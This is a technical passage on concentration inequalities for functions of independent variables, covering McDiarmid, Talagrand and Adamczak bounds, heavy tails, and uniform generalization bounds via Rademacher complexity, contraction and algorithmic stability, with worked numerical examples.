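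Regrouping the inputs sometimes solves the problem. If f is the average of the products XᵢYᵢ over n independent pairs, treating each pair as one input makes f an ordinary average of sub-exponential variables, so Bernstein's inequality applies.

For other statistics the supremum is not a problem. If the inputs are random vectors and f is the length of their sum, replacing Xₖ by an independent copy X′ₖ changes f by at most the length of Xₖ − X′ₖ, whatever the other vectors are. Maurer and Pontil use this to bound the length of a sum of vectors, and the same idea gives uniform bounds over some hypothesis classes.

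### Differences that are usually small

Sometimes one input can change f a great deal, but only in rare configurations. *On the method of typical bounded differences* (Warnke, 2012) gives the example of a random graph in which each pair of n vertices is joined independently with probability p. Let f be the number of triangles. Adding or removing one edge changes f by the number of common neighbours of its two endpoints, which can be as large as n − 2 but is usually near np². With n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the largest possible change is 998 and the usual change is about 10. The expected number of triangles is about 166,000, but McDiarmid's margin at δ = 0.05 is about 958,000.

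The bound in Warnke's inequality depends mostly on how much the statistic typically changes when one input changes. It also includes a small multiple of the worst-case changes, which must still be finite, and a term for the probability of an atypical configuration. For large n, the inequality shows that the number of triangles in a random graph on n vertices concentrates when the edge probability p is as small as n^(−2/3+ε), for any fixed ε > 0, whereas McDiarmid's inequality already fails at n^(−1/3).

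Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, removes that last requirement. Suppose f has bounded differences on a set of configurations that occurs with probability 1 − p, and behaves arbitrarily elsewhere. Let m be the expected value of f given that the configuration is in the set, and let C be the sum of the cᵢ. Then, for t ≥ pC,

P( |f − m| ≥ t ) ≤ 2p + 2 exp( −2(t − pC)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

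Combes constructs a function that equals f on the good set and has bounded differences everywhere, then applies McDiarmid's inequality to it. Conditioning on the good set instead would generally make the inputs dependent, and the inequality requires independent inputs.

The bound is centred on m because f may be far from its expected value. Combes gives an example with n fair bits, where f = 2ⁿ if all the bits are zero and f = 0 otherwise. The expected value is 1 for every n, but with n = 20, f equals 0 in all but about one case in a million.

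This result can handle sub-Gaussian inputs through truncation, but the resulting margin is wide. Among 1,000 standard normal losses, the probability that any exceeds 4.89 in absolute value is at most 0.001. Among samples where none does, changing one loss changes the average by at most 0.0098, and the margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.43, five times as wide as necessary. The margin is too wide because truncation replaces a standard deviation of 1 with a range of nearly 10.

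### Euclidean distance and the cube of signs

Some statistics, such as the length of the vector of losses and the largest loss, have Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1. This condition is much stronger than having l1 Lipschitz constant 1, so one might hope that the deviations of such statistics don't grow with n. McDiarmid's and Kontorovich's inequalities don't use the stronger condition, and their margins for these statistics grow like √n.

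A function f of n independent standard normal inputs satisfies P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2) for every n if its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 1. This bound can fail for bounded inputs. Huang and Tikhomirov (2023), in *On dimension-dependent concentration for convex Lipschitz functions in product spaces*, recall that a non-convex function of n random signs can have Lipschitz constant 1 and a variance of order √n.

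The distance to a set is one such function. Let A be the set of sign vectors whose entries add up to zero or less, and let f(x) be the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest member of A. If the entries of x add up to S > 0, the nearest member differs from x in S/2 entries, each by 2, so f(x) = √(2S). S is typically about √n in size, so f varies on the scale n^(1/4). With a million signs, f is 0 about half the time, is about 45 when S = 1,000, and has a standard deviation of about 21. A function of a million independent standard normal variables with the same Lipschitz constant has a standard deviation of at most 1.

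The distance is large because A has no points between the corners of the cube. Adding all the points between A's members gives its convex hull. A vector with S = 1,000 is only 1.4 from the hull, because half a million entries can each move down by 0.002. The distance to the hull is a convex function because the hull is a convex set, but f, the distance to A itself, is not convex.

Michel Talagrand proved in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* that convexity is enough to restore the bound. In the form that *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) uses, the inputs are independent and lie between 0 and 1, f is convex with Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1, and M is a median of f. Then

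P( |f − M| ≥ t ) ≤ 4 exp( −t²/4 ).

The margin does not depend on the number of inputs, and at δ = 0.05 it is 4.2. For example, the length of a vector of a million independent uniform losses is about 577, and with probability 95% it is within 4.2 of its median. McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of 1,358 for the same length. The mean and the median differ by at most 4√π, or about 7.1.

The proof uses the convex set A on which f is at most M. A point where f exceeds M + t is at least t away from A, because f has Lipschitz constant 1. Talagrand shows, by induction on the number of inputs, that the expected value of exp(distance²/4) is at most 1/P(A), which is at most 2 here. Markov's inequality then gives P(f ≥ M + t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/4), and a similar argument bounds the lower tail.

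For inputs in an interval of width d, rescaling changes the exponent to −t²/(4d²). Published constants don't always agree. *A note on the improved sparse Hanson-Wright inequalities* (2025) gives 4 exp(−t²/4) for a deviation of Kt when the inputs lie between −K and K. Rescaling the unit-interval version gives the weaker bound 4 exp(−t²/16) for the same inputs and deviation, because the interval has width 2K.

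According to *On Orlicz spaces satisfying the Hoffmann-Jørgensen inequality* (2023), Talagrand's theorem requires only that the inputs be uniformly bounded, while concentration of all Lipschitz functions requires strong conditions on the inputs' distribution. For averages, one can replace "bounded" with "sub-Gaussian", but that does not justify making the same replacement in Talagrand's theorem.

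### A maximum that keeps its spread

The replacement fails for the largest of n independent variables, which is convex and has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Uniform Hanson-Wright type concentration inequalities for unbounded entries via the entropy method*, give a counterexample that Radosław Adamczak suggested. Choose a number r ≥ 4 and let X be symmetric, with

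|X| = 1 with probability 1 − exp(−r), and |X| = √r with probability exp(−r).

The expected value of exp(X²/2) is at most exp(1/2) + exp(−r/2), which is below 2, so the sub-Gaussian norm of X is at most √2 for every r. The large value grows with r, but its probability shrinks fast enough to keep the norm bounded.

With n = exp(r) independent copies, the probability that none has the large value is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37. The maximum of the |Xᵢ| is therefore 1 with probability about 0.37 and √r with probability about 0.63. For r = 16, there are about 8.9 million copies and the maximum is either 1 or 4.

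| r | Number of copies | Maximum, probability 0.37 | Maximum, probability 0.63 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 1 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 1 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 36 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 6 | 2.41 |
| 64 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1 | 8 | 3.38 |

Since r = ln n, the spread grows like √(ln n). No bound of the form C exp(−ct²), with constants that depend only on the sub-Gaussian norm, can hold, because it would keep the spread below a fixed limit for every n. The average of the same variables does not have this problem, because one value of 4 among 8.9 million moves it by less than a millionth.

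The growth is slow. Wrongly using the squared norm, 2, in place of the squared width in Talagrand's bound gives 4 exp(−t²/8). The counterexample contradicts this formula only from about r = 29, or four trillion copies, so no ordinary simulation with this variable would reveal the error. A sample would also be unlikely to reveal the variable's large values. With r = 16, the chance that 1,000 observations include even one value of ±4 is about one in 9,000.

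Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also rule out a weaker inequality, which would only require f to stay below a constant multiple of its expected value plus a sub-Gaussian term. This inequality fails with fewer copies, n = exp(r)/r. The maximum then equals √r with probability about 1/r, while its expected value stays close to 1. At probability 1/r, a sub-Gaussian term allows a deviation of order √(ln r), which is far below √r when r is large.

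The variable in this counterexample changes with n, but a single fixed distribution can fail too. Huang and Tikhomirov quote an exact criterion for when one distribution gives a dimension-free sub-Gaussian bound for all convex Lipschitz functions. For some c > 0 and all s, t > 0, the probability of exceeding t + s must be at most 2 exp(−cs²) times the probability of exceeding t, and the same must hold in the lower tail. The normal distribution meets this criterion, and the maximum of 8.9 million absolute normal values has a standard deviation of only about 0.2. A variable whose absolute value is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−1), exp(−4), exp(−16), exp(−64) and so on, is sub-Gaussian but fails the criterion, because its tail probability is constant between consecutive values and the gaps between those values grow without limit.

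An evaluator who wants to apply Talagrand's theorem to unbounded losses has to examine the shape of the tail, because an upper bound on its size is not enough.

### Truncation and the logarithmic factor

A weaker theorem holds for all sub-Gaussian inputs. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy show that a convex Lipschitz function deviates by more than t with probability at most exp(−ct²/B²), for t above a constant multiple of B. Here B is the sub-Gaussian norm of the largest |Xᵢ| and c is an unspecified constant.

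1. Cut off the inputs at eight times the expected value of the largest |Xᵢ|, setting any larger input to zero. The truncated inputs are bounded, so Talagrand's theorem applies to them.
2. By the Lipschitz property, truncation changes f by at most the Euclidean length of the vector of removed values.
3. Markov's inequality shows that with probability at least 7/8 nothing is removed. When a sum of independent non-negative terms is usually zero, the Hoffmann-Jørgensen inequality bounds its expected value by a multiple of the expected value of its largest term. The removed vector therefore has a length of order B.

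If every input has sub-Gaussian norm at most K, then B is at most of order K√(ln n), and the bound becomes exp(−ct²/(K² ln n)). This exponent is weaker than the one in Talagrand's theorem by a factor of ln n.

Huang and Tikhomirov found the best possible version. If M is a median of f, the probabilities of f ≥ M + t and of f ≤ M − t are both at most

exp( −c t² / (K² ln(2 + K²n/t²)) ).

The logarithm shrinks as t grows. The table shows the factor by which it divides the exponent when n is one million. For the truncation bound, this factor is 13.8 in every row.

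| Deviation t | Factor in the exponent | Factor in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| K | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| 10K | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 100K | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000K | 1.1 | 1.05 |

The proof repeats Talagrand's induction without truncation, using a distance that records how far each input moves, whereas the original records only whether it moves. Each step treats sets that lie mostly at moderate values of the new input separately from sets that lie far out in its tail. The constant in the induction also depends on the deviation t, which makes the logarithm shrink.

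A variable with only two values shows that the logarithm has to be there. Let Xᵢ equal K√(ln(1/θ)) with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of exp(Xᵢ²/K²) is 2 − θ, so the norm is at most K. Let f be the Euclidean length of the vector, and let m = nθ be the expected number of non-zero inputs. The typical length is t = K√(m ln(1/θ)), but with probability close to exp(−m) all inputs are zero and the length falls by t. Solving for m gives

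exp(−m) = exp( −t² / (K² ln(n/m)) ),

which matches the theorem up to constants. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 10, for example, the typical length is 10.7K, and it drops to zero with probability 0.00005.

The logarithm matters less when the statistic is large. A vector of a million inputs with variance 1 has a length of about 1,000, so the result is still informative if the logarithm widens the margin from 4 to 15. *Full large deviation principles for the largest eigenvalue of sub-Gaussian Wigner matrices* (2023) uses truncation to extend Talagrand's inequality to random symmetric matrices with N rows, and calls the logarithmic loss "more than sufficient" for its purposes. The exponent for its convex statistics is of order N²/ln N, while the events it studies have probabilities of order exp(−cN). For N = 1,000, N²/ln N is about 145,000 and cN is 1,000c.

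For the maximum itself, the bound adds nothing to what a union bound over the n variables gives, because the largest of n sub-Gaussian variables is at most of order K√(ln n) and the margin is of the same order.

For an average, the theorem is valid but gives a wider margin than necessary. An average of n losses has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1/√n, and for a deviation of ε the factor in the exponent is ln(2 + K²/ε²). With K = 1 and ε = 0.086, this factor is 4.9, which more than doubles the margin even before accounting for the unknown constant c. The general Hoeffding inequality avoids both the logarithmic factor and the unknown constant.

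### Heavier tails

For functions that are Lipschitz in l1 distance, heavier tails cause the same difficulties as they do for sums. Li and Liu (2024), in *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables*, compare f directly with a sum. Let dᵢ be the distance between two independent copies of the i-th input, and let eᵢ be independent random signs. If f has l1 Lipschitz constant 1, then for every convex function h,

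E[ h(f − E[f]) ] ≤ E[ h(e₁d₁ + … + eₙdₙ) ].

Taking h(x) = x² gives a bound on the variance. If f has l1 constant 1/n, like an average, and each input has standard deviation s, the variance of f is at most 2s²/n. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a margin at most √2 times as wide as for the average. Higher powers of x bound higher moments of f in the same way, provided the inputs have those moments. When E[exp(|Xᵢ|^α)] is finite for some α ≤ 1, Li and Liu obtain a tail bound that is Gaussian for small deviations and of the form exp(−ct^α/ln(n+1)) for large ones.

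Without a Lipschitz condition, these bounds need a supremum over the other inputs, as Maurer and Pontil's do. This has been called a major weakness because some form of boundedness remains necessary. Maurer and Pontil also have a sub-exponential version of their theorem, with the same two ranges as Bernstein's inequality and no logarithm. It too requires a supremum, so it doesn't cover the product xy either, even though that product is sub-exponential.

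For convex functions that are Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, the logarithm gets worse. Huang and Tikhomirov consider inputs for which E[exp(|Xᵢ|^p/K^p)] is at most 2, with p below 2. Their bound is the sum of two terms,

2 exp( −c t^p/K^p ) + 2 exp( −c t² / (K² (ln n)^(2/p)) ),

where c depends on p, and for p between 1 and 2 they show that no better rate is possible. The first term is the chance that one input alone produces the deviation, and the second comes from many inputs together. In the sub-exponential case, p = 1, the second term divides the exponent by (ln n)². With a million inputs the margin is then wider by a factor of 13.8, compared with at most 3.7 for sub-Gaussian inputs. The first term takes over when t/K exceeds roughly (ln n)², or 191.

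Under a power law, the loss is no longer logarithmic. The maximum of n draws from the Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ is of order n^(1/3), and so is its spread. The middle half of the maximum's distribution runs from about 90 to 151 for a million draws and from about 900 to 1,510 for a billion.

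## Bounding every hypothesis in a class at once

A bound for one fixed hypothesis limits how often a sample makes that hypothesis look much better than it is, but different samples can do this for different hypotheses. Suppose a learner has 20 hypotheses, and 5% of samples understate the risk of each one by more than its bound allows, with no overlap between these sets of samples. Every sample is then misleading about exactly one hypothesis. That hypothesis tends to have the lowest empirical risk, so a learner who picks the lowest may choose it every time. The bound may then never hold for the chosen hypothesis, even though it holds with probability 95% for each of the 20.

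The usual remedy is to bound the largest gap over the class of hypotheses from which the learner may choose,

G = sup over h of ( R(h) − R̂(h) ),

where R(h) is the risk of h, R̂(h) is its empirical risk, and sup is the maximum or, for an infinite class, the smallest upper bound. If G is at most ε, the chosen hypothesis has a generalization gap of at most ε, however the learner chose it. The only restriction is that the learner must fix the class before seeing the data.

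### A finite class

The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. With K hypotheses, we can let each one's bound fail with probability δ/K. If all the losses are sub-Gaussian with the same σ, the one-sided general Hoeffding inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ σ √( 2 ln(K/δ) / n ).

The losses of different hypotheses may depend on one another in any way, which matters because the learner evaluates all of them on the same data. The proof does not itself require bounded losses, since it only applies the single-hypothesis inequality once to each of the K hypotheses.

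A similar argument bounds the expected value of G. For any λ > 0, exp(λE[G]) is at most E[exp(λG)], because the exponential is convex. That in turn is at most the sum of K MGFs, or K exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ gives

E[G] ≤ σ √( 2 ln(K) / n ).

With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.12 for a thousand hypotheses and 0.17 for a million.

The logarithm comes from the exponential tail. If we know only that each loss has a finite variance s², combining Chebyshev's inequality with the union bound gives a margin of s√(K/(nδ)). The table compares the two margins for n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and σ = s = 1.

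| Hypotheses | Sub-Gaussian losses | Finite variance only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 141 |

For non-negative losses, weaker conditions are enough to get a bound that grows with the logarithm of the class size. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* credits Gholamali Aminian with a union bound for finite classes that requires only a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2.

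In principle the union bound covers any model stored on a computer, because the model has finitely many possible settings. A model with 1,000 parameters stored in 16 bits each has 2^16,000 settings, so ln K is about 11,090. With a million data points and σ = 1, the margin is 0.15, provided that one σ is valid for every setting. With 45,000 parameters, the margin reaches 1. The bound counts two hypotheses separately even if they make almost identical predictions, and it gives no finite margin for a class with continuous parameters, where K is infinite.

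### Three steps to a bound for infinite classes

Rademacher complexity measures a class by how well its losses can match random noise on the data. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent Rademacher variables, and let ℓ(h, Zᵢ) be the loss of hypothesis h on the i-th data point. The complexity of the losses is

Rad = E[ sup over h of (1/n)(ε₁ℓ(h, Z₁) + … + εₙℓ(h, Zₙ)) ].

The Rademacher complexity of a single hypothesis is zero, because the random signs average out. If the class can produce any pattern of zero and one losses on the sample, the hypothesis that best matches the signs has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the complexity is 1/2.

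Suppose first that all losses lie between 0 and B. Changing one data point changes each empirical risk by at most B/n, so it changes G by at most B/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any statistic with this property, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

G ≤ E[G] + B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The second term, the fluctuation term, equals the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a single hypothesis and doesn't depend on the size of the class.

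The next step, symmetrization, bounds E[G] by 2·Rad. The risk of h is its expected empirical risk on a second, independent sample Z′₁, …, Z′ₙ. Moving this expected value outside the supremum can only increase the result, so E[G] is at most the expected supremum of

(1/n) Σ ( ℓ(h, Z′ᵢ) − ℓ(h, Zᵢ) ).

Exchanging Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th difference without changing the joint distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference by εᵢ and split the sum into two halves, each contributing at most Rad. Maurer and Pontil stress that this step doesn't require bounded losses. The complexity is also close to necessary, since *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the reverse argument gives a closely related lower bound.

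The last step is the contraction lemma. It bounds the complexity of the losses by the complexity of the predictions, which is often easier to calculate. If the loss on each data point is a Lipschitz function of the prediction with constant κ, then

Rad(losses) ≤ κ · Rad(predictions).

Meir and Zhang (2003), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms*, give a short proof that replaces one loss at a time. Let φ be the loss on the last data point as a function of the prediction f, and let c(f) stand for all the other terms. Averaging over the two values of the last sign gives

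½ sup over f and g of ( c(f) + c(g) + φ(f) − φ(g) ),

because the positive and the negative sign each have their own best predictor, f and g. The difference φ(f) − φ(g) is at most κ|f − g|. Exchanging f and g leaves c(f) + c(g) unchanged, so the supremum is the same without the absolute value. Reading the first step backwards then gives the original expression with κf in place of φ(f). The same replacement works for every other data point.

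Together, the three steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2κ · Rad(predictions) + B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For a linear predictor w·x whose weight vector w has length at most L, the w that best matches the noise points along ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ. The expected squared length of that sum is the sum of the squared input lengths, so if inputs have length at most r, the complexity is at most Lr/√n in any dimension. If L = r = 1, labels lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is absolute error, then κ = 1 and B = 2. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.063 and the fluctuation term is 0.077.

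Constants vary between papers. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, include the factor 2 in their definition of the complexity and take absolute values inside the supremum. They also use an older contraction lemma that requires the loss to be zero when the prediction is zero, so they subtract the loss of the zero prediction and bound it separately. This raises their fluctuation term to √(8 ln(2/δ)/n). At n = 1,000 this is 0.17 for losses between 0 and 1, compared with 0.039 above.

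### What boundedness and the Lipschitz condition contribute

Boundedness matters only for the fluctuation term, and the Lipschitz condition only for the complexity term, so neither can replace the other.

The zero-one loss of a linear classifier is bounded but not Lipschitz, since it jumps when w·x changes sign. Dividing every weight vector by 1,000 divides the complexity of the predictions by 1,000 but doesn't change their signs, so the losses and their complexity stay the same. In a space with at least n dimensions, linear classifiers can usually produce any pattern of errors on n data points, so the complexity of their losses is 1/2 and the bound is useless.

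Bartlett and Mendelson therefore bound the zero-one loss from above with a Lipschitz cost. One such cost is a ramp that equals 1 for wrong predictions and falls linearly to 0 as the margin (the label times the prediction) rises from 0 to γ, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. For γ = 0.1, L = r = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the error rate of every classifier in the class is at most its average ramp cost plus 0.021.

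A class with a single hypothesis has zero complexity, but if the loss is absolute error and the labels are heavy-tailed, the empirical risk can still be far from the risk, as it is for Catoni's worst-case distribution.

The Lipschitz condition also has to concern the right variable. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, compare two uniform bounds. If the loss is Lipschitz in a linear prediction, the gap shrinks like 1/√n whatever the dimension. If it is only known to be Lipschitz in the d parameters, the bound they quote is of order

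√( d ln(n) ln(d/δ) / n )

for a Lipschitz constant and parameter vectors of size 1. With d = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this expression is 0.37, while 1/√n is 0.001.

### The largest loss on a single data point

When the loss is unbounded, symmetrization and contraction still work, but McDiarmid's inequality does not. The concentration of G depends on how much one data point can change it, which in turn depends on the envelope, the largest absolute loss of any hypothesis in the class on that data point. Assuming that each hypothesis separately has a sub-Gaussian loss doesn't control the envelope.

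Let each data point have d independent standard normal coordinates. Hypothesis j predicts zero for coordinate j, and its loss is the absolute error |Zⱼ|. Every hypothesis has a risk of 0.80 and a loss that is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. The envelope is the largest |Zⱼ|, which is typically 3.4 for a thousand coordinates, 5.0 for a million and 21 for 10¹⁰⁰. With infinitely many coordinates, it is infinite on every data point. For any sample, the learner can then find a hypothesis whose empirical risk is arbitrarily close to zero, but its true risk is still 0.80.

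In this example, the complexity also becomes infinite. A variation keeps the complexity small but ruins the fluctuation term. The coordinates are divided into groups k = 1, 2, 3, …, and each hypothesis has one coordinate as its loss. Group k has about exp(k²)/k⁴ independent coordinates, each equal to k with probability exp(−k²) and 0 otherwise. The expected value of exp(X²) is below 2 for every coordinate X, so all the sub-Gaussian norms are at most 1, and σ = 0.71 works for every loss. But the probability that some coordinate in group k is non-zero is about 1/k⁴, so the envelope is at least k with probability about 1/(3k³), a power-law tail.

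With n = 1,000, the largest excess of any hypothesis's empirical risk over its true risk is typically about 0.02. In one in a million samples, it is at least 0.69, because some hypothesis has a loss of at least 693 on a single data point. For one fixed hypothesis, the general Hoeffding inequality with σ = 0.71 gives a margin of only 0.12 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

These rare large losses make a hypothesis look worse than it is. In the other direction, *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* shows that for non-negative losses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

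G ≤ 2 · Rad + √( 2 M₂ ln(1/δ) / n ),

where M₂ is the largest expected squared loss of any single hypothesis. The envelope doesn't appear. To see why, remove the i-th data point from the sum and find the hypothesis with the largest gap on the others. Putting the point back lowers G by at most that hypothesis's loss on it, divided by n. The other data points determine this hypothesis, so the i-th point is new data for it, and a bound on its own second moment is enough.

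In the example with groups, M₂ is 0.37, and the second term is 0.10 at n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If the variance is infinite but the expected value of the loss to the power 1.5 is at most 1 for every hypothesis, the corresponding term is 0.21 at δ = 0.05. The complexity must still be finite, and with infinitely many independent normal coordinates it is infinite even though M₂ is 1.

### Adamczak's inequality

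A two-sided bound has to take the envelope into account. Let f run through a countable class of functions with mean zero, such as losses minus their risks, and let Z be the largest value of |f(X₁) + … + f(Xₙ)| over the class. Let v be the largest variance of any of these sums, and M the largest |f(Xᵢ)| over all functions and all data points. Adamczak (2007), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, proves that for any η between 0 and 1 and any θ > 0 there is a constant C such that

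P( Z ≥ (1+η)E[Z] + t ) ≤ exp( −t²/(2(1+θ)v) ) + 3 exp( −t/(C‖M‖) ),

where ‖M‖ is the sub-exponential norm of M. The lower tail obeys a similar bound. For heavier tails of the sub-Weibull type, the second exponent becomes a power of t below 1.

The first term is nearly what a normal approximation would give for the hypothesis with the largest variance. The second allows for one data point producing a huge loss. For the average Z/n, the variance contributes a margin of order 1/√n and the maximum contributes one of order ‖M‖/n. In a large sample, a large envelope therefore matters much less than it would in place of B in McDiarmid's bound. The inequality's drawbacks are that C is unspecified and that the factor 1 + η multiplies the expected value. In the example with groups, the envelope has a power-law tail, so ‖M‖ is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

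The proof uses the same truncation as Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's theorem, but replaces Talagrand's theorem with Klein and Rio's bound for bounded classes.

The maximum over the data points has to stay inside the norm. Adamczak shows that replacing ‖M‖ with the largest norm of the envelope at any single data point makes the inequality false, even for a class with one function. Let X equal r or −r with probability exp(−r)/2 each, and 0 otherwise. Its sub-exponential norm is at most 1 and its variance is r²exp(−r), so a sum of exp(r)/r² independent copies has variance 1. The probability that at least one copy is non-zero is about 1/r², and the sum is then usually r or −r. For r = 20, there are 1.2 million copies and the probability is about one in 400. The simplified inequality would require the probability of a sum this large to fall exponentially in r.

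Pisier proved that ‖M‖ is at most a constant times ln n times the largest norm at a single data point. For a million data points, ln n is about 13.8. Adamczak shows that no smaller power of ln n would be enough.

Meir and Zhang give an explicit constant under a stronger condition. They assume that the expected value of the supremum over the class of cosh(2λℓ(h, Z)) is at most exp(λ²M²/2) for every λ > 0. Here M is now a fixed number, and cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). Because the supremum is inside the expected value, this is a sub-Gaussian condition on the envelope. The fluctuation term is then M√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). For a single standard normal loss, M = 2 and the term is twice the one-sided Hoeffding margin.

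### Lipschitz losses and unbounded data

The envelope can be hard to analyse directly. Maurer and Pontil bound the fluctuations by the size of the data instead. Suppose that every function in the class, as a function of the data point X, is Lipschitz with the same constant L in some norm, and that the length of X in this norm is sub-exponential. Their Theorem 4.4 states that for n ≥ ln(1/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

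G ≤ 2 · Rad + 16e · L · ‖X‖ · √( ln(1/δ) / n ).

Here ‖X‖ is the sub-exponential norm of the length, which they define as the largest value of (E[length^p])^(1/p)/p over p ≥ 1. Their theorem bounds how far empirical risks exceed risks, and applying it to the negatives of the functions gives this version.

The proof treats the largest gap as the norm of a sum of random vectors, which the paper's concentration theorems cover. Each data point contributes one vector, which lists its centred loss under every hypothesis, divided by n. Replacing the data point X with an independent copy X′ moves its vector by at most L/n times the distance between X and X′. As with sums, the condition n ≥ ln(1/δ) lets a single square-root term cover both the Gaussian and the exponential range.

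The constant 16e is about 43.5. For L = 1, ‖X‖ = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the fluctuation term is 0.075, compared with 0.0012 for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.0012 would take about 3,800 times as much data. At n = 1,000, the fluctuation term is 2.4, which is too large to be useful when ‖X‖ = 1.

Stronger tail conditions give better constants. Moving one data point changes the largest gap by at most L/n times the distance moved, so the gap is Lipschitz in l1 distance. Kontorovich's inequality therefore applies if the distances between data points are sub-Gaussian. For example, suppose a learner chooses a constant prediction for a standard normal quantity, with absolute error as the loss. At n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the fluctuation term is 0.0035 under Kontorovich's inequality and 0.060 under Theorem 4.4.

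In high dimensions, the length of a data point can be far larger than the spread of any one prediction. Suppose x has 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and the class consists of the functions w·x for all w of length 1. Each w·x is a standard normal variable, but x has a length of about 100. With a million data points, the largest average over the class is the length of the mean of the data points, which is about 0.1. It exceeds its expected value by more than 0.0024 with probability at most 5%. Theorem 4.4 gives a fluctuation term of 7.5, and Meir and Zhang's theorem gives 0.49. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge this poor dependence on the dimension. They argue that in many applications the data are a bounded signal plus noise of small norm, so their length stays moderate.

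### Absolute, Huber and squared loss

Absolute error is Lipschitz in the label as well as in the prediction, with constant 1. The Huber loss has the same property if it becomes linear at an error of 1. Contraction and Theorem 4.4 therefore both apply to these losses. For linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most L, inputs X and labels Y, Maurer and Pontil obtain

G ≤ (8/√n) · ( L‖X‖ + ‖Y‖ ) · ( 1 + 2e√ln(1/δ) ),

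which already includes the complexity. With L and both norms equal to 1, this is 0.17 at n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05.

Squared error has a Lipschitz constant only if the errors are bounded, so for normally distributed labels no constant is valid. The problem already appears with constant predictions θ for a standard normal label Y. The gap of θ is

R(θ) − R̂(θ) = 1 − (average of Y²) + 2θ · (average of Y).

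The first two terms are the same for every θ, and their difference obeys Bernstein's inequality. The last term depends on θ. If θ is limited to values between −1 and 1 and n = 1,000, this term adds 0.05 to the expected largest gap. If θ can be any number, the largest gap is infinite unless the average of Y is exactly zero. With absolute error, the largest gap stays finite because the gap for very large θ is just the average of Y.

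A learner who minimizes the empirical squared error still does well in this example. The chosen θ is the average of Y, which has an expected risk of 1.001, compared with 1 for the best possible prediction. The uniform bound fails because of hypotheses that this learner would never choose, and small-ball methods avoid the problem by not requiring a two-sided bound over the whole class.

If every prediction θ in the class lies between −T and T, we can also bound changes in the squared loss without a fixed Lipschitz constant. Replacing the label y by y′ changes the loss by at most |y − y′| · (|y| + |y′| + 2T), which is sub-exponential for normal labels. Birrell (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives*, proves a version of McDiarmid's inequality for bounds like this one that depend on the data, along with a complexity bound for classes that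 are only locally Lipschitz.

Birrell applies these results to denoising score matching, a way of training generative models that adds Gaussian noise to the data. The noise makes the loss unbounded even if the data are bounded. The learner can draw the noise as often as desired, and Birrell shows that with many draws per data point, the noise's contribution to the fluctuation term averages out.

Maurer and Pontil avoid the contraction lemma for principal subspace analysis, which looks for the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace that minimizes the average squared distance between a data point x and its projection. This distance is quadratic in x but linear in xxᵀ, so they can bound the largest gap by the length of an average of random matrices. If the length of x has sub-Gaussian norm 1, then for k = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.49 for all projections at once.

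## Bounding the gap through the stability of the learning algorithm

A uniform bound has to cover hypotheses that the learner would never choose. An alternative is to measure how much the hypothesis A(S), which the learning algorithm A produces from a sample S, depends on any single data point. An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing any one training point changes the loss at every possible test point by at most β. For example, suppose the learner predicts the average of n training labels that lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is absolute error. Replacing one label moves the average by at most 1/n, so β = 1/n.

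A penalty on large weights also makes an algorithm stable. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, study algorithms that minimize the empirical risk plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Suppose the loss is convex and Lipschitz in the prediction with constant 1, and inputs have length at most 1. Replacing one data point changes the slope of the objective by at most 2/n, while the penalty makes that slope grow at a rate of at least 2λ. The minimizer therefore moves by at most 1/(λn), which is also an upper bound on β. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove a point instead of replacing it, so their bound on β is half as large.

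### McDiarmid's inequality applied to the gap

Let D(S) be the generalization gap of A(S), and suppose that all losses lie between 0 and M. Since D is a function of n independent data points, we can apply McDiarmid's inequality once we bound how much D can change when a fresh point Z′ᵢ replaces Zᵢ.

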